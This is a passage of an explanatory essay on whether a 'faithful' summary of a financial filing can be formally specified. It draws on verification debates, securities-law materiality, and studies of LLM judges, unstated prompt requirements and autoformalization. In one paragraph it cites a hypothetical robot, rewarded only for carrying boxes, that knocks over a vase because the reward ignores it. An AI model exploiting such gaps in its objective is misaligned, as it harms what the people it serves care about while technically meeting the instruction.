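Leslie Lamport, who had answered the 1979 paper at the time, later took a similar view of that earlier dispute. In a note on his *Letter to the Editor*, he says De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions. He thinks they presented a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and an unrealistic kind of verification that only its most naive supporters defended.

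On the whole, the replies refute the claim that verification is impossible or useless. Fetzer later insisted that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. His worry about hardware hardly matters for a summary, since the invented sentence would be misleading even if the processor worked perfectly. But none of the replies provides a way to prove that a specification expresses what somebody wants.

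Barwise, who defended verification, distinguished a correct program, which carries out the intended algorithm, from a correct computer system, which does the intended job in the world. Proving that a system is correct would require a reliable mathematical model of its surroundings and users, including what a user believes and wants. He thought modelling the computer or the solar system was easy by comparison. For a summary of a filing, most of the difficulty lies in modelling the user, because "leaves its reader with no false picture" is a requirement about what somebody will believe.

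Researchers in the field now say much the same. *Testing Specifications In Dafny* (2024), about a programming language with a built-in verifier, states that a verified system's guarantees are only as strong as its specification. Because people have found faulty specifications in practice and nobody can prove a specification correct, it proposes testing them instead. *Specification Engineering* (Chechik, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a week-long seminar for specialists, who found that they disagreed about what a specification is. Some reserved the word for descriptions of expected behaviour, while others included almost any software document, even the code. A working group on quality found no shared definitions of what makes a specification good. It noted that some of the relevant qualities depend on an informal understanding of the field in which people will use the software.

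### Compilers and PDF files

Despite this, people have written excellent formal specifications for some systems. *Specifications Don't Exist*, which Mike Dodds wrote for the software research company Galois in 2025, distinguishes systems that are difficult to verify from those that are merely expensive to verify. Verifying GCC, a widely used compiler, would be very expensive, but researchers know how to do it because they have already verified a smaller compiler. Nobody knows how to verify a web browser, because nobody can formally define one.

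Dodds lists five features that the most useful formal specifications often have. Compilers, parsers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels (the small central parts of some operating systems) fit them naturally, and these are also the systems researchers have succeeded in verifying. A compiler translates a program from one language into another, and its specification mainly requires the translated program to behave like the original. The table compares a compiler and a summary on the five features.

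| Feature | Compiler | Faithful summary |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematically clean | Both languages can have exact rules of meaning | "No false picture" refers to a reader's beliefs |
| Easy to reason about | The user knows how the translated program will behave | The user doesn't know which facts the summary will contain |
| Encapsulated: a clear line separates inside from outside | The two programs settle whether the translation is right | The answer also depends on the reader and the purpose |
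| Broadly agreed upon | Designers and users want the same behaviour | Competent analysts may want different facts |
| Stable under change | A faster compiler must meet the same requirement | A new kind of risk can change what a summary must include |

The filing and the summary alone don't determine whether the summary is faithful, since the credit officer and the journalist reached different verdicts on the same pair of texts. The task is therefore not encapsulated, even though the model receives one text and returns another. One part of the requirement, "contains no figure that contradicts the filing", is easier to specify. It is fairly clean, widely agreed and stable, which is why summaries can be checked against XBRL facts.

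The PDF format shows how a specification can fail even under good conditions. The PDF Association maintains a written standard, many programs implement it, and almost any device can open a PDF. Galois spent several years formalising the format as part of SafeDocs, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. Dodds reports that the resulting specification described neither what existing PDF readers do nor what his team thought they should do.

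Someone who can't open a document tends to blame the program that displays it, so every such program repairs malformed files, each slightly differently. In a large collection, some files clearly follow the standard and others are clearly built to exploit a weakness, but most are neither, and nobody can say whether they are good or bad.

Summaries probably have a similar middle ground. Almost everyone would reject a summary that gives revenue as $650 million and accept one that reports all four facts. But whether a summary can mention the settlement without its size, or the customer without the date, depends on who is asking. A formal definition would have to either accept or reject each of these summaries. Summaries are also harder to specify than PDF because they have no written standard, while PDF has one, even if people disagree about it.

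### Is there an impossibility theorem?

The arguments above rule out certain forms of formal definition, but they do not prove that no formal definition of faithfulness can exist. A rule that tests claims one at a time cannot detect omissions, and a rule that must satisfy every possible reader permits no real summarising. A theorem that ruled out all definitions would have to state exactly what they failed to capture, and that statement would itself be a formal definition of faithfulness. There is still no definition that the people who write, read and check summaries would accept.

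Informal ideas sometimes acquire formal definitions, and Barwise gives area as an example. People measured fields for thousands of years before mathematicians defined the Lebesgue integral, and he thinks there is something very close to a proof that it matches the ordinary notion of area in normal circumstances. This works because people agree on a few simple principles: the area of a rectangle is its length times its width, moving a shape does not change its area, and the areas of separate pieces add up. When made precise, principles like these determine the area of an enormous range of shapes. For summaries, people agree that the filing must support each statement, but nobody has found similar principles that determine which facts a summary may leave out. If the answer depends on the reader's purpose, it may be a mistake to look for a single definition for all readers.

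The limits of what can be formally specified can also change. Galois notes that compilers and microkernels are easy to specify only with tools that took half a century to develop. Someone may one day find a useful formal account of what a lender needs to know.

Undecidability results, which show that no program can solve certain problems in every case, are not the reason a faithful summary is hard to specify formally. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. In the same year, he and Alonzo Church showed that no program can decide, for every pair of formulas in first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether one entails the other.

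The question "Is this summary faithful?" has no agreed exact meaning. This problem is different from undecidability, which concerns questions that do have one. "Does this program stop?" has a definite answer in every case, but Turing proved that no single method finds it every time. People can still prove that a particular program stops, which is why verified compilers exist. The entailments needed for a revenue figure are also simple enough for a solver to handle easily.

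Suppose that no filing is longer than ten million characters and no summary longer than ten thousand. The number of possible pairs of filing and summary is then finite. If each pair had a definite correct verdict, a program could in principle look it up in a table, so the question would be decidable. The table would be far too large to build, and somebody would still have to decide which verdict to enter for the invented summary.

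The length of proofs is also limited. De Millo and colleagues cite Albert Meyer's calculation that a computer able to decide the truth of simple formulas up to a thousand bits long would have to fill the observable universe, even if its components were the size of protons. That limit, too, applies to formulas whose meaning is already exact, and a faster computer would not help anyone choose the right formula for "faithful".

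### Could a language model be the definition?

A formal check does exist in one sense. An LLM judge is a program, and if its developer fixes the model, prompt and settings and removes any randomness, it computes a function J that takes a filing and a summary and returns "pass" or "fail". One could therefore define a summary as faithful if J returns "pass". This definition is exact, and any computer with enough memory can apply it.

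But suppose J passes the invented summary. A credit analyst would say that J's verdict was wrong. Under the proposed definition it couldn't be, because any summary that J passes is faithful. The analyst's complaint makes sense, so people must be using some other standard when they call a summary faithful. J may be a good or bad guide to that standard, but running it doesn't make its verdict authoritative. A different model or a reworded prompt also gives another function, K, which may fail a summary that J passes. Both functions are computable, so computability is no reason to follow one over the other.

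J would also be a poor specification by Galois's criteria. Its billions of numerical weights are not a clean description, nobody can tell from them what a summary must contain, and the meaning of "faithful" would change whenever the developer released a new version.

Human experts are in the same position, since an analyst's verdict is not correct just because an analyst gave it. Smith observes that people don't normally expect one another to be provably correct. They look for someone reliable, with experience and good judgement, knowing that this person will sometimes be wrong. An LLM judge could earn trust in the same way, through its record on cases where the right answer can be found by other means. In the FinVerify experiments, for example, the company's filed numbers supplied the answers independently, so Guan and colleagues could count how many correct answers the judge had rejected.

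Specialists disagree about using language models to verify outputs. One working group at the seminar that Chechik and colleagues describe listed LLM judges among the promising approaches for tasks with no conventional way to check the result. Another group strongly rejected using language models for verification itself and wanted them only to generate and explain specifications, with people doing the validation.

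### Could a fixed test be the definition?

The other option is to stipulate a definition of "faithful" rather than look for its true meaning. A bank could define a faithful summary as one that passes a published test. Suppose the test requires every claim to match the filing and requires the summary to mention revenue, any one-time item, any customer that accounts for more than 10% of revenue, and any loan covenant. Reviewers can apply such a test consistently, and with a suitable format a program could do much of the checking.

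The following summary passes because every statement is true and every required subject appears: "Revenue rose 12% to $560 million, including a one-time licence settlement. A major customer's contract runs until March. The company expects to meet its loan covenant." But the reader doesn't learn that the settlement accounts for three quarters of the growth, or that the customer has not renewed.

The bank could then require the size of each one-time item and the status of each contract. The next summary might supply both in its last line, after three paragraphs about new products. The same thing happened in the factoring example, where excluding 1 and 14 still left −1 and −14. In the extreme case, as with Ladkin's specification that is equivalent to "true", every summary passes and the bank learns nothing from the result.

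The test grows with each correction. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* describes a similar effect in software, which it calls "specification inversion". A complete formal specification of a messy real-world application is often longer than the application and harder to write. Similarly, a formal test for a one-sentence summary could easily need several pages of rules.

Repeated correction also makes the test weaker evidence. De Millo and colleagues point out that agreement between a program and its specification is meaningful only if people arrived at the two independently. In practice, developers change each in light of the other, and the paper accepts that they should. If a bank keeps rewriting its test until its favourite summaries pass, the test and the summaries will agree, but their agreement will be little evidence that the summaries serve its lenders.

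A fixed test is adequate when it checks everything that anyone wants. If the bank needs only four figures from each filing for its database, it can ask for those figures and check each one. That is a different request from "summarise this filing faithfully", and a credit officer still has to judge whether four figures are enough to decide on a loan.

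## What does an expert know that the instruction does not say?

A credit officer deciding whether four figures are enough for a loan uses knowledge that is in neither the filing nor the request for a summary. This includes knowledge of the bank, the company's past, and the habits of people who write filings. An experienced analyst told to "summarise this filing faithfully" applies this knowledge without being asked, and much of the summary's value depends on it.

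### What an analyst would add to the invented summary

The analyst has to know who will read the summary and what that person must decide. If a bank is considering a three-year loan to the invented company, the contract that ends in March matters more than last quarter's growth, because most repayments will fall due after March. The customer on that contract accounts for 31% of the $560 million in quarterly revenue, or about $174 million. Without that revenue and the licence settlement, $341 million would remain, 39% less than the headline figure. A trader who plans to sell the shares tomorrow might care more about how revenue compares with forecasts.

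Those forecasts are usually not in the filing. Suppose stock market analysts had expected revenue of $520 million and had not foreseen the settlement. Reported revenue beat their forecast by $40 million, but without the settlement it would have fallen $5 million short.

An expert also compares the filing with earlier ones. Last quarter, management might have written that it expected to meet the loan covenant "for at least the next twelve months". If it now writes only that it expects to meet the covenant, the omission could be the most important news in the filing. A model given only the latest filing cannot detect the change.

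The analyst has read many filings and can also recognise boilerplate, the standard wording that companies repeat from year to year, often for legal protection. Almost any company could print the sentence "The loss of a major customer could harm our results". A disclosure that a customer that provides 31% of revenue has not renewed is specific and new, but it may appear in the same list of risks and in similar language.

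An expert also knows which caveat belongs to which headline. The settlement qualifies the 12% growth. The unrenewed contract may qualify the statement about the covenant, because many covenants limit debt relative to earnings, and losing nearly a third of revenue would probably reduce earnings sharply. A filing can present these facts many pages apart without connecting them.

The analyst's employer will have conventions too. One bank may want growth figures that exclude one-time items, the name of every customer that accounts for more than 10% of revenue, and a statement of how close the company is to breaching each covenant. Another may want three bullet points and a recommendation. New employees probably learn these conventions as much from old reports and colleagues' corrections as from a manual.

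Finance professionals notice when a summary lacks this knowledge. In *Comparing Open-Source and Commercial LLMs for Domain-Specific Analysis and Reporting* (2025), two experts compared 20 summaries by GPT-4o and 20 by a locally run model with the human-written summaries that their organisation used. They found the language professional but said that the summaries sometimes omitted key information or included unnecessary details, and that they lacked the figures needed to put changes in context. Neither expert could see how the models had chosen what to include. Two people's opinions of older models are weak evidence about current systems, but their complaints were mostly about selection.

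### Why people leave so much out

People can give short instructions because they share a lot with the listener. Stoica and colleagues mention tone of voice, facial expressions, and a common history and culture, and add that people also ask questions when something is unclear.

In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in a conversation assume they are cooperating. Each expects the other to say as much as the purpose requires and no more, and to be truthful, relevant and clear. A listener can therefore infer things the speaker didn't say. In Grice's example, a philosophy teacher writes a student a reference that mentions only good English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the student is not much good at philosophy, because a cooperative teacher would have mentioned it if he were.

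People draw inferences of this kind from both the request and the summary. A manager who asks for a summary on the morning of a loan meeting doesn't need to add "and tell me if their largest customer might leave", because an analyst who knows about the meeting can work that out. The manager then assumes the summary contains whatever the meeting requires. If it reports 12% growth and doesn't mention a one-time payment, the manager will infer there was none worth mentioning.

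Grice's speakers could state the missing part if they had to, but Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. For example, people can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others but usually can't explain how they do it. Similarly, an analyst may feel that management's sentence about the covenant is unusually guarded, and be able to point to a word or two, without having a rule that would identify guarded sentences in other filings.

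Polanyi's observation limits what an analyst can put in an instruction, but a machine might still acquire the skill. Developers trained software to recognise faces very well by using examples, although nobody had written down how people do it. A language model could learn to recognise guarded sentences the same way. The user would still have trouble checking whether it had learned the right thing, because there is no written rule to compare it with.

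### Incomplete contracts

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare the objectives people give AI systems with contracts. Economists have long argued that almost every contract is incomplete. The parties can't foresee everything that might happen, describing every possibility would cost too much, and a court may be unable to verify some of what matters to them. Contracts work anyway because courts, customs and social norms fill many of the gaps.

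One of their examples is a robot whose designer rewards it for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot may knock it over, because breaking the vase does not reduce the reward. A worker whose contract covers only boxes would walk around the vase. The worker knows the employer would object to breaking it, and neither a court nor a colleague would accept "the contract did not mention vases" as an excuse.

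An analyst who left out the customer would be in a similar position. The request did not mention customers, but few managers would accept that as an excuse. The comparison is less exact for a language model than for the robot, because the model has learned from human writing, including financial reports, and may have picked up many of the conventions. Testing is needed to find out how many it follows.

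Securities law is one of the institutions that fill the gaps an instruction leaves when the task involves financial documents. Judges and regulators have tried for decades to write down which facts a company must not leave out, so their experience is a good indication of how completely anyone can specify them.

### The reasonable shareholder

The leading definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries and wanted to acquire the rest. The two companies sent shareholders a joint proxy statement asking them to vote for the deal. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued both companies, claiming the statement left out important facts.

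The court of appeals had defined a material fact as one that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this too broad, because companies afraid of being sued would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. The Court also described a material fact as one that a reasonable investor would see as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

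The shareholder has to prove only that the missing fact would have carried real weight in the decision, not that it would have changed anyone's vote. The Court's test therefore differs from one that calls a summary faithful if the reader makes the same decision as after reading the filing. A lender might learn about the unrenewed contract, think hard about it and still make the loan. The contract would be material under the Court's test, even though leaving it out would not have changed the decision.

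Whether a fact is material also depends on what else the document contains. The proxy statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board. The Court would not call this omission obviously material, because the statement prominently disclosed National's 34% stake and the fact that National had nominated five of TSC's ten directors. If the statement had left those facts out, the Court said, it would have been misleading as a matter of law. A rule applied to each fact separately can't reproduce this reasoning.

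The two courts also disagreed about the premium offered to TSC's shareholders. The proxy statement cited an investment bank's view that they would receive a "substantial premium" over the market price of their shares. Part of it would come in warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The warrants were trading at $5.25, but the bank had valued them at about $3.50. The court of appeals calculated that the lower value reduced the premium on TSC's common stock from 22% to 2%, and it held that the companies should have disclosed this. The Supreme Court considered share prices from a month earlier, when the companies had set the terms. At those prices the premium was 14%, which the Court would not call insubstantial without a trial. It said that judging what a reasonable shareholder would infer requires "delicate assessments", which it left to whoever decides the facts, such as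 a jury.

### Why 5% is not enough

The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) says that relying on a percentage alone to judge whether an error is material has no basis in law or in the accounting literature. A percentage would be much easier to apply than a jury's view of a reasonable shareholder, and according to the bulletin, some companies and auditors had come to treat errors below 5% as immaterial unless the circumstances were egregious, such as theft by senior managers. The bulletin gives the views of the SEC's staff and is not a formal rule.

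Its example is a company whose errors overstate earnings per share by two cents, or 4%, so the correct figure must be 50 cents and the reported one 52. If analysts had expected 51 cents, the error would make the company appear to have beaten their forecast when it had missed it, even though the error is smaller than 5%.

The staff accept 5% as a first step but want companies to consider the circumstances as well. Relevant questions include whether the error:

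- hides a change in earnings or another trend
- hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations
- turns a loss into a profit
- affects compliance with a loan covenant
- increases managers' pay
- conceals an unlawful transaction.

Several of these overlap with what the analyst added to the invented summary, but the staff say that the list is not exhaustive. They quote the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting rules. In 1980 it concluded that no general standard could take account of everything that goes into "an experienced human judgment". The FASB had also considered measuring materiality by how the market would react, but called this "too blunt an instrument" to rely on.

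Another reason to avoid a fixed threshold is that managers could exploit it. The staff thought investors would want to know if a company regularly overstated its earnings by just under 5%. A vague standard makes this more difficult, though it is harder to apply consistently.

According to the law firm Proskauer, the drug manufacturer in *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011) argued that materiality should depend on whether reports of harm to patients showed a statistically significant increase in risk. The Supreme Court rejected this threshold and applied the "total mix" test again. Thomson Reuters (2024) reported that, 25 years after the SEC's bulletin appeared, experts at a meeting of the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee saw no need to change it, though they thought people might need better training in applying it.

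### Half-truths and silence

The definition of materiality does not settle when a company has a duty to speak. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed part of this question in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). One of Macquarie's subsidiaries stored a heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, effective from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

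Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make other statements misleading. The Court held unanimously that the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is a true statement that leaves out critical qualifying information. A pure omission occurs when the company says nothing, in circumstances that give its silence no special meaning.

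"Revenue rose 12%" without the settlement is very close to a half-truth. The customer's omission is harder to classify. If the covenant depends on that customer's business, the sentence about the covenant is arguably a half-truth too. Otherwise the summary just omits the subject. A blank page contains no statement that could mislead, so it would satisfy a rule against half-truths, just as it satisfies a rule that the filing must entail every claim.

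The law addresses silence through separate duties to disclose, such as Item 303, which requires companies to report known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. After *Macquarie*, a breach of Item 303 supports a private claim under Rule 10b-5(b) only if the omission makes a statement misleading, but the SEC can still enforce Item 303 itself. A user who asks for a summary wants it to avoid half-truths and to include the things that matter. Item 303 addresses the second need with a list of subjects, but the list uses the word "material", so applying it still requires judging what a reasonable investor would consider important.

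### Fair and balanced

The rules for brokers come closest to governing summaries. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises US brokerage firms, and its Rule 2210 covers what they send to customers and the public. FINRA's *Communications with the Public* explains that these communications must be fair and balanced and give readers a sound basis for evaluating the facts. The trade publication ThinkAdvisor (2024) adds that firms may not omit a material fact if leaving it out would make the communication misleading in context.

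FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* classifies communications partly by who receives them. A written message to 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days counts as correspondence, and material that goes only to institutions has its own category. A program could apply these definitions by checking a mailing list. It would have more trouble with the questions that FINRA suggests firms ask themselves, such as whether a message balances a product's benefits with its key risks. Someone has to decide which risks are key and how much space to give them. FINRA kept "fair and balanced" as the governing principle in its 2026 guidance to firms.

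These texts narrow the disagreement, but none of them removes the need to imagine a reasonable reader. A person who knows them will look for one-time items, missed forecasts and covenant problems, and will ask whether each favourable statement needs a qualification. Much of an expert's knowledge seems possible to write down, which raises the question of how much of it a language model needs to be given.

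### What models supply without being told

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. The three tasks were explaining computer code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task, the researchers collected 20 plausible requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather. They used GPT-4o to generate candidates from existing prompts, possible failures and observed errors, then kept those that at least one of three human annotators considered important.

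Each prompt in the main experiment stated only 10 of the 20 requirements. A script or an LLM judge checked every output against all 20. On a sample, the LLM judges' decisions matched people's 95.6% of the time. The researchers counted a model as having guessed an unstated requirement if more than 98% of its outputs met it.

The models guessed 41.1% of unstated requirements on average. They guessed 70.7% of format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but 22.9% of conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances. This is discouraging for filing summaries, because much of what the analyst adds is conditional. For example, an instruction to say if a large customer may leave matters only when one may, and most summaries would look fine without it.

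Developers were not especially good at choosing what to write down, since the models already met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts without being asked. The models' guesses about unstated requirements were also unstable. When developers moved to the next version of a model, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, was 48% less likely than the May version to give answers that were easy to skim. A bank that had tested its summaries on one version could therefore lose a quality it valued after an update, even if its prompt stayed the same.

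None of the tasks was financial, and the models are now old. The study found that the stronger models guessed more, so the 41.1% is probably too low for current systems. The difference between common and conditional requirements seems more likely to persist, because meeting a conditional requirement depends on anticipating the circumstance in which it applies.

### What models choose to keep

Summarising also requires a model to rank the facts in a document by importance. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025), Trienes and colleagues inferred this ranking by asking 13 models to summarise the same documents in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They assumed that a model with less space drops the least important content first.

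To track the content, they listed questions that summaries of each kind of document tend to answer, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" For each question, they extracted the answer from the full document, split it into atomic claims (the smallest statements that can be true or false on their own) and calculated what fraction of the claims each summary supported. The highest-ranked questions were those that even a 10-word summary could answer. The documents were abstracts of medical trials, related-work sections of papers on language technology, discussion sections of astrophysics papers, and meeting transcripts.

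Eighteen experts then rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the rankings using a correlation coefficient, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| A model's summaries with its own summaries in another run | 0.98 |
| A model's summaries with the ratings it gave when asked | 0.33 |
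| A model's stated ratings with experts' ratings | 0.32 |
| A model's summaries with experts' ratings | 0.24 |

The models were thus very consistent in what they kept, so asking the same model again would mostly produce the same selection. But their choices were only weakly related to what experts called important, and a model's answer about what is important would not reliably predict what it includes.

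Experts and models differed on what a summary should prioritize. All three physicians gave the highest rating, 5, to whether a summary of a medical trial reports the significant statistical results, because doctors look for them. The same question scored 2.5 on an equivalent scale in the models' summaries. For the broader context of an astrophysics paper, the models' score was 4.6 and the experts' average was 2.4. Two of the five experts gave it the lowest rating, saying that it was not relevant and that experts would supply the context themselves.

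Other results make the 0.24 harder to interpret. A baseline that filled the same length with randomly chosen text reached 0.22, so the method may not distinguish good selection from bad very well. The comparison used 200-word summaries, and the medical abstracts averaged only 290 words, which left little to cut. The experts also disagreed. The correlation between their ratings was 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for medical trials, but only 0.26 for the language-technology papers and 0.16 for astrophysics. Trienes and colleagues caution against treating the ratings as a correct answer, since the summaries people write may not match their ratings. Nobody told the experts what the summary was for, and they might have agreed more if they had known who would read it and what decision that reader had to make.

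### Asking the user

A human analyst who is unsure about any of this can ask. Stoica and colleagues describe two ways for a model to handle an unclear request, such as a question about the journey from Venice to Paris. It can ask which cities and means of transport the user has in mind, or it can answer and state its assumptions so the user can correct them. For the invented filing, the model could ask "Is this for a loan decision?" or begin its summary with "This summary assumes you want reported revenue, including one-time items."

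Evidence from other fields suggests that questions help when a model asks them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier evaluation of AI agents that fix reported software problems from incomplete instructions. The agents solved more of the problems when follow-up exchanges supplied the missing information, but they had difficulty detecting that an instruction was ambiguous. Yang and colleagues cite similar findings about ambiguous user requests.

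It is hard to detect that the instruction "Summarise this filing faithfully" leaves something out, because it looks complete. It is grammatical, it comes with a document, and any model can produce a plausible answer straight away. A model would have no reason to ask whether the summary is for a lender or a journalist unless it recognised that they need different ones.

The user's answers to clarifying questions may not be enough. A user can say that the summary is for a loan, but not whether an unrenewed customer contract is important enough to include, because a user who hasn't read the filing doesn't know that the contract exists. A model that generates the question "Should I mention that a customer with 31% of revenue has not renewed?" has already done the difficult part, picking that fact out of a hundred pages. Answering questions about every fact that might matter would take the user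 as long as reading the filing.

### How far a longer instruction goes

The remaining option is to write more of the context into the prompt. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) includes selection rules for financial summaries that go well beyond "summarise faithfully". Under these rules, the model should give each number with the comparison that makes it meaningful, such as the previous year's figure or the analysts' consensus. It should keep facts that explain why results are strong or weak, as well as liquidity, material risks and guidance about the future. It should leave out boilerplate and vivid details that are unlikely to affect an investment judgement.

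These rules replace a vague request with specific things to look for, so a model would be more likely to mention both the settlement, which explains why growth looks strong, and the customer, which is a risk to future revenue. The rules can also include conventions that no model could guess, such as a bank's preference for growth without one-time items.

The rules do not explain how to recognise a material risk. The model should include risks "when they affect the investment judgment" and caveats only when they "materially change the interpretation". An analyst can work out roughly what these phrases mean, and a good model may be able to as well, but both have to use the judgement that the rules were meant to guide. A user could replace "material" with a threshold of 5%, but would then run into the problems that the SEC's staff described.

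Some of the missing context is also facts rather than rules. The prompt restricts the model to what the source contains. This sensibly guards against invented figures, but it also prevents the model from comparing revenue with forecasts if the filing doesn't include them. The user would have to supply the forecasts, the previous filing and perhaps the loan agreement.

Rules can also conflict. The same prompt tells the model not to include positive and negative facts mechanically, and not to force neutrality when the source points clearly in one direction. A brokerage firm that sent the summary to customers would also have to meet FINRA's balance requirement. A summary can satisfy both the prompt and FINRA if the writer finds the right proportion of positive to negative facts, but neither text gives that proportion as a number.

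Another problem with long lists is that models do not follow every item. When Yang and colleagues stated a single requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for the smaller Llama 3.3. If each of 19 requirements had an independent 85% chance of being met, an output would meet all of them only about 5% of the time. Newer models probably do better, but even at 98.7% each, more than a fifth of outputs would miss at least one requirement.

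One method that Yang and colleagues tested searched for the best subset of requirements to state in the prompt, leaving out those the model already met by default. It improved average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%. The search checks outputs against every requirement on a list, whether or not the prompt states it, so somebody must first draw up the list. If the list doesn't require summaries to mention customers who may leave, the search won't detect that a summary left one out.

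## Can a model translate the instruction into logic and check that?

A longer list of requirements is still in English, so a person or a model has to decide whether a summary meets each item. Autoformalization is an attempt to have a program decide instead. A language model translates the English into a formula, and a solver checks the output against the formula by fixed rules.

### From a sentence to a verdict

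Suppose a bank wants its summaries to "mention every customer that accounts for more than 10% of revenue". An automatic check could work as follows:

1. A language model writes the requirement as a formula: for every customer c, if share(c) > 10%, then mentioned(c).
2. A program or another model fills in the facts. In the invented example, the filing gives one customer a share of 31%. The summary leaves that customer out, so mentioned(c) is false.
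3. A solver tests whether these facts satisfy the formula. They don't, so the check rejects the summary.

The solver's deductions are as dependable as arithmetic, but the check also depends on how a model reads the instruction, the filing and the summary. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) call the guarantee conditional, because a solver certifies what follows from the formula it receives, not that the formula expresses the original text. Several of them work at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which has deployed this design in its automated reasoning checks. An accuracy figure for such a product means little unless it covers the translation as well as the solver's deductions.

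A wrong translation can easily go unnoticed. Suppose the model mistakenly writes share(c) < 10%. A summary that mentions the 31% customer passes the correct formula. It also passes the wrong one, because the filing names no customer below 10%. Anyone who tested the check on this summary would see the expected verdict. But the wrong formula also accepts a summary that leaves the customer out, which the correct formula would reject.

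Singh and colleagues collected 950 translations of 197 problems, leaving out any that the solver could not process. Of these, 260 gave the same verdict as a reference formula without being equivalent to it. Checking the verdict alone would miss these errors, so the researchers trained a language model to read the problem and the formula and estimate whether they match. Given one correct and one incorrect translation, the model ranked the correct one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 86% for a method based on agreement among five samples. That is a good result, but the guarantee now depends on a second language model. The training labels also came from comparison with one reference formula per problem, so any mistake in a reference carried over to the labels.

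### What "remove duplicates" leaves open

Even a very short request can have two good translations. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026), of Microsoft Research, gives the example "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user wants [1, 2, 3, 4], with a single copy of each number. Another wants [1, 3, 4], without any number that appeared twice. Language models typically write code for the first user. Lahiri's specification for the second has two conditions:

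- Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list.
- Every number that occurs exactly once in the original list is in the result.

These conditions reject [1, 2, 3, 4], as the second user would want. But they accept [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4], because they don't restrict the order of the result or how often a number appears in it.

Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. The two conditions are sound for the second user but incomplete. GPT-4 left a similar gap in a specification for finding the common elements of two lists. The specification required only that each element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no repeats, so an empty list would pass. Expert reviewers missed the gap and labelled the specification "strong". An automatic test exposed it by altering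 correct outputs and measuring how many of these the specification rejected.

Someone still has to supply the correct outputs for such a test. Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately say whether a specification is right, because the intent exists only in the user's head. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) treat the user's intent as the set of all programs the user would accept, and point out that no one can test directly whether a program belongs to that set. A user who asks for "a file at /some/path" probably has views on who should own the file and who may read it, but the request leaves out both.

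Their system, Astrogator, therefore shows the user a formal query that reads almost like English. Once the user confirms the query, Astrogator checks generated code against it. On 21 tasks in a language for configuring computers, it verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. These figures measure agreement with the query, and the system does not protect a user who confirms a wrong query.

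TiCoder, which Lahiri helped to develop, asks the user about examples instead. It generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. If the request is to find the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder may ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. A user who wants each shared element only once answers "no", and TiCoder discards the programs that return [2, 2]. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-generated code that participants evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the improvement is large for answering a few questions.

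The method would be harder to use for summaries. Programs written for the same request often agree on most inputs, so when they disagree, the request is probably ambiguous. Ten summaries of one filing will differ in almost every sentence, but most of the differences won't matter. A bank could instead show a credit officer short invented cases, such as a company whose largest customer has not renewed, and ask whether a summary must mention the fact, which the officer could answer without reading a filing. The answers would make useful tests, but only for situations someone had thought of.

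### Faults in specifications written by people

A human expert could write the formula instead, but experts also make mistakes. CLEVER is a set of 161 small programming problems, each with an English description and a reference specification that a person wrote in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A model must write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the reference. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference.

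In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited the benchmark using agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. They found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted every finding.

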